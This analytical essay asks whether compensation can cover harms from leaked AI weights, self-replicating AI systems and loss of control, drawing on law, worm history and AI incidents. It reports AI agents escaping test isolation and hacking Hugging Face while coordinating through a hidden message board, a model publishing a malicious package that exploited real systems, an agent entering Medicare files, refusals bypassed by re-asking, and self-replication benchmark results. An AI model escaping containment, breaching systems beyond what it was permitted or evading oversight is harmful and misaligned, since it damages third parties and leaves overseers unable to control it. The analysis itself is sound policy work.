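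When a model's weights leak, the developer loses commercial value because rivals can offer the same model without paying to train it. A court can estimate that loss, and an insurer can cover it. Everyone else faces a higher chance of later harm, for instance from criminals who have removed the model's safeguards. Until that harm happens, no one knows when it will occur, how large it will be or who will suffer it.

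### Suing over a lost secret

US trade secret law protects valuable information that a business keeps to itself. Closely guarded model weights should qualify, since they are expensive to produce and give their owner an advantage over competitors.

Courts often describe the loss of a trade secret as permanent. The best-known statement comes from the Second Circuit's *FMC Corporation v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co., Ltd* (1984). Frederick Fierch, a former supervisor at the insecticide maker FMC, had joined a Taiwanese competitor and written to potential customers, promising to use his experience of making FMC's product. The appeals court ordered an injunction against him. It held that a trade secret once lost is "lost forever", and that the loss cannot be measured in money damages.

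Some judges took this to mean that any theft of a trade secret causes irreparable harm. The same court, the Second Circuit, corrected them in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009), a dispute over subway brakes. Wabtec had made the brakes under a licence, and after the licence expired it probably used Faiveley's secret drawings to keep supplying New York. The court said that judges might presume irreparable harm if a thief is likely to spread the secret. But a thief who only wants to profit from the secret has the same reason as the owner to protect it. In that case the owner loses sales, which damages can often repay in full, so the court cancelled the injunction against Wabtec.

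Levinson (2009) objected that this gave Wabtec a compulsory licence, because it could keep using the secret without Faiveley's consent as long as it paid later. His complaint resembles Goodin's about the man who finds that someone has sold his house at an excellent price. Other courts are more willing to help the owner. Under Texas law, according to the law firm Finnegan, a judge may presume harm when the defendant has the secrets and is in a position to use them. In *Invesco Inst. (N.A.), Inc. v Deutsche Inv. Mgt. Ams., Inc* (2010), a New York case about investment software, the judges did not presume harm, but they upheld a finding of irreparable harm because the owner would probably lose business that was hard to value.

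An owner can still collect damages for a secret that is permanently lost. Federal law lets the owner claim its actual loss and any further gains the thief made, or else a reasonable royalty. A judge can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, won an injunction against its competitor EOFlow but lost it on appeal, partly because damages could remedy any lost sales, according to Patently-O's *Trade Secret Misappropriation Preliminary Injunction Reversed* (2024). A jury then awarded Insulet $452 million, which the trial judge cut to about $59 million. The size of that cut suggests that courts can value a stolen secret, but only roughly.

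It matters a great deal to the developer whether a thief keeps the weights or publishes them, but the public may be in danger either way. A criminal who steals a model to attack hospitals has good reason to keep his copy private. The developer might then lose no sales, and its claim would not include the hospitals' losses.

### Suing over a risk

The hospitals could not sue before the attack either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages over those reports. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk that TransUnion would someday send out their reports was not enough on its own. The Court accepted that a sufficiently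 imminent risk can justify an injunction, but an injunction is little use once a file is circulating.

After a leak of dangerous weights, nearly everyone would be in the position of the 6,332. They would have to wait until someone used the model to hurt them, then find someone to sue and prove that the harm would not have happened without the leaked copy.

### What happened after real leaks

Meta shared the LLaMA weights only with researchers whose applications it approved. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies and download tools, but people had already saved the files and kept sharing them, and nobody recovered those copies.

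Meta may even have gained from the LLaMA leak. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were now improving its model for free. A leak can thus increase the risk to other people even when the developer has no loss to claim for. The added risk from LLaMA was modest by today's standards, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download a better model, Llama 2.

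A more recent theft hit Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that give people and programs access to other systems. In the second, intruders entered through a cloud provider and reached datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, according to the Russian magazine Инк. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also reports that the breach affected weights. At least some of the models were unfinished, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

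Fireworks has been revoking the stolen keys, which makes them useless. An owner cannot disable copied weights this way, because they run on any suitable computer that holds them. As of mid-November, Fireworks did not appear to have recovered any copies.

The breach also harmed people who had never dealt with Fireworks. Инк reports that Uber, a customer, had to tell almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data such as their addresses and licence numbers. Another customer, the programming tool Cursor, said an attacker had used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Nobody could have known on the day of the theft who would install it.

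Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had two security incidents but has not reported losing weights in either. In March 2026, a wrong setting left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included drafts announcing an unreleased model, and apparent copies of those drafts soon appeared online. In October, the startup Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

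Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). Even if a court awarded damages, the new models would still have the copied abilities.

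### Knowledge that people cannot give back

People cannot choose to forget something the way they can delete a file. The court in the insecticide case could forbid Fierch to use FMC's secrets, but it could not make him forget them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that could be enough to get a capable person started, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts are dangerous. Model weights resemble a data hazard because someone who knows that a powerful model exists still needs its weights to run it.

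All three hazards arose in a dispute over bird flu. In 2011, teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka found that altered versions of the H5N1 virus could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March, unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

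Cutting the details would have reduced the data hazard but done little about the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference and the public quarrel drew attention to the work. Withholding the details would have been the easier mistake to correct, because the board could change its mind, as it did, but nobody could have withdrawn them after June. That favoured waiting, unless the delay itself was likely to cause deaths. No publicly known attack has drawn on the papers, which counts slightly in favour of the decision to publish, but anyone who wants to misuse them will still be able to read them decades from now.

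Compensation had no obvious role in this dispute. The scientists wanted to give their findings away, so no owner lost revenue from publication. The only potential loss was to the public, and nobody could say who would suffer it or how large it would be.

### Does the harm fade?

The best objection to treating a leak as a permanent loss is that secrets in AI do not last long. Several companies release open models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how far these trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day since the start of the year, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. A thief who stole the best closed model might therefore have it only four months before anyone could download an equally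 good one. Meta gave away a better model less than five months after LLaMA leaked.

The objection makes the developer's part of the loss easier to compensate. Suppose a leak costs a developer $100 million a month in profits that it would have lost to open models after four months anyway. The loss is then about $400 million, which an insurer could estimate in advance.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI's estimate is six months if the open model's estimated score must strictly exceed that of the model it is catching. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some private testers may have run open models through services that degrade them.

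The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

Epoch AI also found that an open model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. The leaked Anthropic drafts described such a plan, with a small group of customers testing the new model's hacking abilities before wider release. If the weights had leaked instead of the drafts, attackers could have started at the same time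 as the defenders.

Suppose that a leaked model brings a 0.1% chance each month of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that the leak adds no risk once an equally capable open model exists. With these invented numbers, the expected cost of the leak rises by about $1 billion for each month until such a model exists.

| Time until an open model catches up | Chance of disaster that the leak adds | Average cost of that chance |
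|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| 7 months | 0.7% | $7 billion |
| 5 years | 5.8% | $58 billion |

With a four-month lag, a government could fine the developer $4 billion for careless security, which would make a disaster less likely by giving other developers a reason to be careful. But if a disaster happened, it would still cost the victims $1 trillion. Even if the government had saved the whole fine for them, it would cover only 0.4% of that.

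The last row matters because developers do not release everything they build. Epoch AI could compare only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. The measured lag is therefore weak evidence of how soon the public would get an equivalent to a withheld model. AISI similarly warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

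The danger also remains after open models catch up, contrary to what the objection assumes. The leak is then less to blame, because the public faces the same danger from a model that somebody released on purpose, and nobody can recall that model either. AISI writes that open release of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody is watching. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

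Wide availability might reduce the danger if it helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another source in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue, but the company has unusually good access to AI, so Papadatos's point seems more relevant to most potential victims.

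Open models make it harder for those victims to get compensation. A year after a leak, an attacker might be using the stolen weights or an equally good model he downloaded legally. Unless investigators can tell which, a hospital may be unable to prove that the developer's carelessness made any difference.

### Which conditions fail

The developer's loss can meet all five conditions of compensation if the thief is a solvent company that a court can compel to pay. Even after publication, the developer can lose no more than the secret's full commercial value. The public's loss fails most of the conditions, even when the developer is rich and willing to pay.

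| Condition | The developer's commercial loss | Everyone else's risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A living recipient | Met, since the company can take the money | Fails until the victims are known, and permanently for those who die |
| A finite sufficient sum | Met, since the model's commercial value is the upper limit | Unknown until the harm happens, and fails for deaths |
| A loss that has stopped growing | Fails while the copies cost the company more sales, and met once the secret is worthless | Fails while dangerous copies remain in use |
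| A payer with means outside the loss | Met if the thief is solvent or the developer is insured | Met for small harms, but may fail for a catastrophe |
| Working institutions to enforce payment | Met against a known company, but fails against an anonymous or foreign thief | Fails for risk alone, and often later for lack of proof |

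## What happens to compensation when the cause of harm copies itself?

Unlike leaked model weights, a self-replicating AI system could spread without people copying it. The number of copies, and the harm they did, could keep growing even after a court had taken everything from whoever started the first one.

Courts usually award damages once, so they need a loss that has ended or one they can forecast. If a roofer can never work again, a judge can estimate what he would have earned before retiring. Even a loss that never ends can be compensated if it is steady, because $10.4 million at 5% interest would pay someone $10,000 a week indefinitely. But no sum would cover a weekly loss that keeps doubling.

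### Growth and removal

Suppose each copy of a system makes new copies at a rate r, while people and security software remove copies at a rate c. Starting with N0 copies, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0·e^((r − c)t)

Each copy does damage d per unit of time. If c is greater than r, the copies die out, and adding up the damage over all future time gives

Total damage = d·N0/(c − r)

Otherwise, total damage has no limit until something outside the model stops the growth, such as a shortage of computers.

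If 10 copies double every week, there are 10,240 after ten weeks. If each does $1,000 of damage a week, the total by then is about $14.8 million. An insurer could pay every victim in full that day and owe another $14.8 million a week later, because paying victims changes neither how fast the copies multiply nor how much damage each one does. Money slows the growth only if somebody spends it on finding and deleting copies or on closing the gaps they spread through.

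The table shows what removal achieves against the same 10 copies if r is 0.8 a week.

| Removal rate c, per week | Number of copies | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | Doubles every week | No limit |
| 0.8 | Stays at 10 | No limit, but a steady $10,000 a week |
| 0.9 | Halves every seven weeks | $100,000 |
| 1.6 | Halves every six days | $12,500 |

Removal prevents far more damage if it starts early. If the copies double for ten weeks before anyone raises c to 0.9, there will be 10,240 of them, and they will do another $102 million of damage while they die out. Forecasts are also sensitive to small errors in c when c is only slightly above r. An insurer that expected c to be 0.9 from the start would owe twice as much as planned if c turned out to be 0.85.

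### NotPetya, a worm that insurers paid for

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have tested this reasoning for decades. The most expensive was NotPetya, which a hacking group in Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). The hackers hid it in accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, and it spread to the worldwide networks of multinational firms.

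At the drug company Merck, the worm infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The second 10,000 took longer than the first, presumably because the worm was running out of machines it could reach.

NotPetya scrambled the files on each machine and demanded a ransom to restore them. Some victims paid within hours, but the money was wasted. Crosignani and colleagues explain that the attackers wanted to paralyse Ukraine and had no way to keep track of the codes that would unlock the files.

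Eight large companies reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at Merck in 2017, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Part of this money paid for removing the malware. Maersk, for example, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, with the worst losses among those that had few alternative suppliers. A widely repeated estimate puts the total damage at $10 billion. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the White House cited only "billions of dollars in damage" when it publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

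Merck had property insurance with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. It put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and Merck sued them in 2018. The trial judge pointed out that insurers had known about cyberattacks for years without changing the wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. The New Jersey Appellate Division agreed that the exclusion did not apply.

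Merck's coverage dispute initially involved more than 30 insurers, but only eight remained by the time of the appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). About $700 million was still in dispute with those eight. Merck and the insurers settled on confidential terms in January 2024, just before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024).

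NotPetya is good evidence that money can sometimes compensate for harm from something that copies itself. It spread to at least 64 countries, but it stopped growing, companies could rebuild their machines, and the court saw no evidence that it had injured or killed anyone. Most of the loss was therefore financial and could be calculated. Merck's insurers could also afford to pay, though the last of them took six and a half years to settle.

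The compensation was still patchy. Merck's policies covered its own losses but not those of customers waiting for its products. Many customers of the affected companies borrowed from banks to get through the disruption, but the loans only spread their losses over time. Insurers also learned from the case, and the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, published four model clauses excluding losses from war and cyber war. Some insurers now exclude losses from AI in a similar way.

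### Conficker's slow decline

Another worm, Conficker, lasted for years because most owners of infected machines, unlike NotPetya's victims, had no reason to clean them quickly. It appeared in November 2008 and at first spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the Conficker worm in 62 countries for almost six years. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, infections halve every 18 months and take about ten years to fall by 99%. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its makers.

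Several countries set up centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there than elsewhere. Internet providers may not have passed on warnings about the worm because it was no longer doing much. Germany's centre also opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker. The comparison shows that paying for removal may not raise c by much, though it doesn't prove that such centres are useless.

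Conficker did little damage in those later years because defenders had reduced d instead. Infected machines collected instructions from a changing list of web addresses, which a group of companies and researchers worked out and took control of. The copies survived but received no more instructions. They were not entirely harmless, since a machine with Conficker was probably open to other malware too, but the loss had mostly stopped growing long before the copies disappeared.

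Cutting a worm off from its makers disables it if it depends on them for instructions. That remedy might not work on a copied AI system, because the system might be able to decide what to do next by itself.

### What AI systems have managed so far

No AI system is known to have spread across the internet by copying itself, but systems have become much better at the separate skills this would take. The main evidence comes from *RepliBench*, 86 tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of *RepliBench*'s 20 groups of tasks. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

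UK AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The best models did well on simplified tasks for obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. UK AISI had also not seen any model try to replicate without being instructed to. In its interpretation, a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

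Similar caution applies to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark on which eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts at replication tasks. Some of these tasks only involve copying a file on the same computer, which is much easier and less dangerous than copying it to another computer.

More recent results may be less reassuring. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* (2026), a listing on a website that collects benchmark scores, gives a "responding replica rate" of 6 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 81 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 33 and GPT-5.1 scored 0. The listing doesn't define the units, though the numbers could be percentages of the runs in which a model did not refuse. These second-hand scores on a single test target are weak evidence, but they suggest the 2025 results are already out of date.

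Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an incident that shows how quickly an AI system's software can reach strangers. Anthropic had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure.

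This was not self-replication, because the package contained no copy of the model, and Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test. PyPI's own security systems also removed the package quickly. Finding the victims took longer, because Anthropic discovered this intrusion and two others only when it searched its records after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. If the intruder had been self-replicating, nobody there would have been looking for copies to remove.

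### Would cost and tracing stop the copies?

One objection to the doubling example is that AI copies are expensive to run. Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary PC, but a powerful model needs specialised chips. If each copy needed a server that rents for $20 an hour, or $3,360 a week, the 10,240 copies would cost about $34 million a week. A cloud company would expect payment, and it could check who the customer was and switch off the servers.

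Copies that earned money could pay their own server rent. If each earned $4,000 a week, through honest work or fraud, it would have $640 left after rent. Together, the copies could use that money to rent 19% more servers each week, which would double their number about every four weeks. They might also steal computing power, in which case the victims' losses would include the rent.

Models did relatively well at the earning and buying tasks in *RepliBench*, but in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and all failed. Earning money also attracts attention. In April 2009, Conficker's makers used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, which led police to pursue them harder. The FBI and its partners arrested several people in 2011.

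Adaptation is more worrying than earnings, because it could undo the limits that stopped earlier worms. When defenders began blocking the 250 web addresses that Conficker generated each day, its makers raised the number to 50,000. People had to write that update, but a capable AI system might be able to change its own methods. It might also find a new flaw to exploit once it ran out of machines with the old one.

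An adapting system would also be harder to insure. Conficker's growth and decline were so regular that Asghari and colleagues could fit a simple curve closely to the data from every country. An insurer could have used such a curve to forecast losses. But if copies keep changing how they spread and hide, the values of r and c in the first ten weeks are a poor guide to their values in the next ten.

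For now, cost and tracing are probably enough to stop large models from spreading very far. But prices are falling and the models' skills are improving, so this may change. UK AISI's doubts about real-world replication concerned models released by October 2025, before the jump in hacking ability it measured in April 2026.

### When the conditions fail

While copies multiply faster than anyone removes them, the loss keeps growing, so any payment covers only part of it. The loss can stop growing if removal catches up or if defenders make the remaining copies harmless, as they mostly did with the Conficker worm. If the number of copies levels off instead, an insurer might be able to forecast a steady loss and pay for it as it arises.

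If new victims keep appearing, no finite sum will cover them all, even though a finite sum may be enough for each one, as it was for Merck. The later victims also can't be paid in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. If the copies kill people, those victims can never receive anything.

Greater wealth lets a payer keep compensating people only a little longer. In the doubling example, a payer with $5 billion for compensation would run out of money in the nineteenth week, and one with $10 billion would run out a week later.

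Enforcement depends on finding someone responsible whom a court can reach. That was easy after the PyPI incident because Anthropic came forward and has plenty of money. It was much harder after NotPetya, so Merck spent years suing its insurers instead of the Russian government.

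## Who could pay whom after people lose control of an AI system?

Merck could sue its insurers because the NotPetya worm had damaged neither the courts nor the insurers' finances. People who lose control of an AI system might not have working courts or insurers who can pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

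Others use "loss of control" for much smaller incidents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article relaying NBC News, describes California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and made only 27 of those cases public. It therefore helps to separate three degrees. A loss of control is brief if people end it within days or weeks, lasting if it continues for months or years and costs a great deal to end, and permanent if nobody ever ends it. All known cases have been brief.

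### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off certain safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents got around the isolation on 8 July and searched for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets.

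The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took passwords and keys for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public parts of the site. According to SGGP, Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets but had not affected other models, apps or software packages. None of this improved the agents' test scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

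OpenAI needed several attempts to regain control. Its staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents had knocked out an internal service by overloading it, OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI linked them to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Responders then stopped the test and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

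Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents worked together through a hidden message board. The account of the containment therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired outside security experts to check its main findings.

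By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to investigate what its agents had done. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget, and none of that money went to Hugging Face.

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to publish records of everything the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and no payment seems to have become public since.

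Most of the benefit of the $100 million would have gone to possible future victims, and the sum was not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss. Some security researchers blamed the attack on OpenAI's failure to set up its test properly. The Next Web suggests that, if they are right, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. That may be a fair point about who should pay for everybody's defences, but Hugging Face had to clean up the same servers either way.

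*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group is seeking an injunction to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a California law passed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

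California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested its models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state is also seeking compensation for affected parties, according to Al-Ahed News' *California Sues OpenAI Over AI-Driven Cyberattack on Hugging Face*. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet that relays agency reports, so this detail needs confirmation. If it is right, the victims might receive money without suing.

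Money could make up for most of what Hugging Face lost. The company still exists, its engineers' time has a price, the agents have stopped, and OpenAI can afford to pay and can be made to by courts. The copied code and data are harder to put right, for the same reason that leaked model weights are. A brief loss of control could also do far worse damage than this one did. Forlini mentions that a similar attack could happen to a hospital. Patients who died in such an attack could not be compensated, even if people regained control within hours.

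### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data entered three Australian government websites. On one, the portal of the public health insurer Medicare, it reached files not meant for the public. OpenAI did not notice until August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email address, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

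The files contained general Medicare data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. If none were accessed, there may be no patient to compensate, and the harm to privacy was mainly that an outsider's software got into a place where people expect their records to be safe. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor.

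The harm to trust was probably larger. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new security measures. OpenAI could repay officials for the time they spent on the breach, but the money would not give anyone a reason to trust it. Trust should not simply return to its old level either, because Australians who had trusted OpenAI to notice quickly when its agents went wrong were mistaken and are better off knowing that.

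Australia's courts and police were working normally, but they had no suitable rule to apply. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police did not investigate. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that can impose penalties. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such conduct. These measures would give companies a reason to be careful, but penalties paid to the government compensate victims only if the government passes the money on to them.

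### What a payment depends on

A court judgment is useful only if the loser has assets, someone enforces it, and the winner can buy something with the money. A lasting loss of control over an AI system could remove any of these conditions.

The developer would be the obvious defendant, but investors value it mainly for the profits they expect from its models. If those models were out of its control and doing damage, its shares might be worthless before the trial began. Insurers keep much of their money in shares and bonds, which would also lose value if the damage spread through the economy. The AI system might have resources of its own, such as cryptocurrency, but it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

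Courts depend on other people to carry out their orders. A judge can order a bank to move money, but the bank can obey only if its staff control its computers. Similarly, the California law against blaming the AI helps a victim only while companies still have to obey California's courts.

Money can fail to compensate people even if every court order is carried out. Suppose the islanders' goods were all locked in one automated warehouse that nobody could open, rather than destroyed by a storm. A court could award an islander $1 million, but there would be nothing for her to buy. Her money would become useful again if somebody opened the warehouse, because the goods would still exist.

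Victims can be compensated after a lasting loss of control of an AI system ends, if a source of money and an institution able to direct it to them have survived. Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991. After a military coalition drove Iraq out, the United Nations Security Council set up a commission to pay victims from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Claimants asked for about $350 billion. The commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million of them and made its last payment in 2022. Many victims waited years, but the scheme worked because the invasion left Iraq's oil and the Security Council intact.

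A loss of control that affected one country or industry might end similarly. If it affected every country at once, no coalition or court would be outside it, and there might be no source of money like Iraq's oil to pay the victims.

Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, a Bloomberg column, that if losing control of an AI system ends in human extinction, "there will be no humans left to sue, so nobody will pay".

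Governments are normally the payers of last resort because they can tax or borrow from people who escaped the disaster. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) cites US government support for terrorism insurance and for nuclear power operators. He argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help from victims of a major disaster. But he adds that governments are "also judgment-proof" when the risk is existential, which is one reason he wants developers to pay fees beforehand.

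### Wealth without control

People might also survive a permanent loss of control and become rich. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to regain it. They note that this could happen despite "material prosperity" and without any sudden disaster. Institutions might hand over one decision after another until people could no longer take them back. A government that hands decisions to an AI adviser but can still dismiss it has not lost control.

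Suppose AI systems run the economy and the state, give everyone $1 million a year and treat people kindly, but no human decision can change anything important. Whether the money makes up for the lost control depends on why people wanted control. In Goodin's terms, a parent who votes only to get better schools has lost a means, which the AI systems replace if they provide schools that are at least as good. A campaigner who wants her town to govern itself has lost the end she was pursuing, and the money can only help her pursue something else.

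Some philosophers think that only people's welfare matters here. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic moral right to a share of political power, and that societies should choose whichever form of government gives the best results. If AI systems governed better than elected politicians, his argument would seem to favour them. Most people already have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, which also seems relevant. One vote among 150 million hardly ever decides an election, and many people who never vote live contented lives.

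Others think that self-government is valuable in itself. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In 1861, John Stuart Mill rejected the idea that a good despot would be the best ruler, arguing that people with no say in their own affairs would become passive and stop developing their abilities. On these views, $1 million a year is like the Mediterranean cruise that Goodin imagines for a bereaved person, because it would not replace what was lost. Voters can remove a government together even though none of them can do it alone, so the weakness of a single vote does not refute these views.

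People sometimes choose less self-government, and prosperity can be one reason. Voters in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific that depends heavily on money from Paris, rejected independence in 2018. They could reconsider in 2020, and rejected it again by a smaller margin. After permanent disempowerment, people could not reconsider. If it happened gradually, they might never have voted on it at all, and would be like the man in Goodin's example who finds that someone has sold his house for an excellent price.

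Whether a payment makes people whole depends on their own judgement, so $1 million a year would probably compensate some people and not others. Perhaps no sum would be enough for people who care about self-government above all. Asking people many years later whether they had been made whole would not settle the question, because the AI systems could have influenced their answers, and people born after the loss of control would never have had any control to lose.

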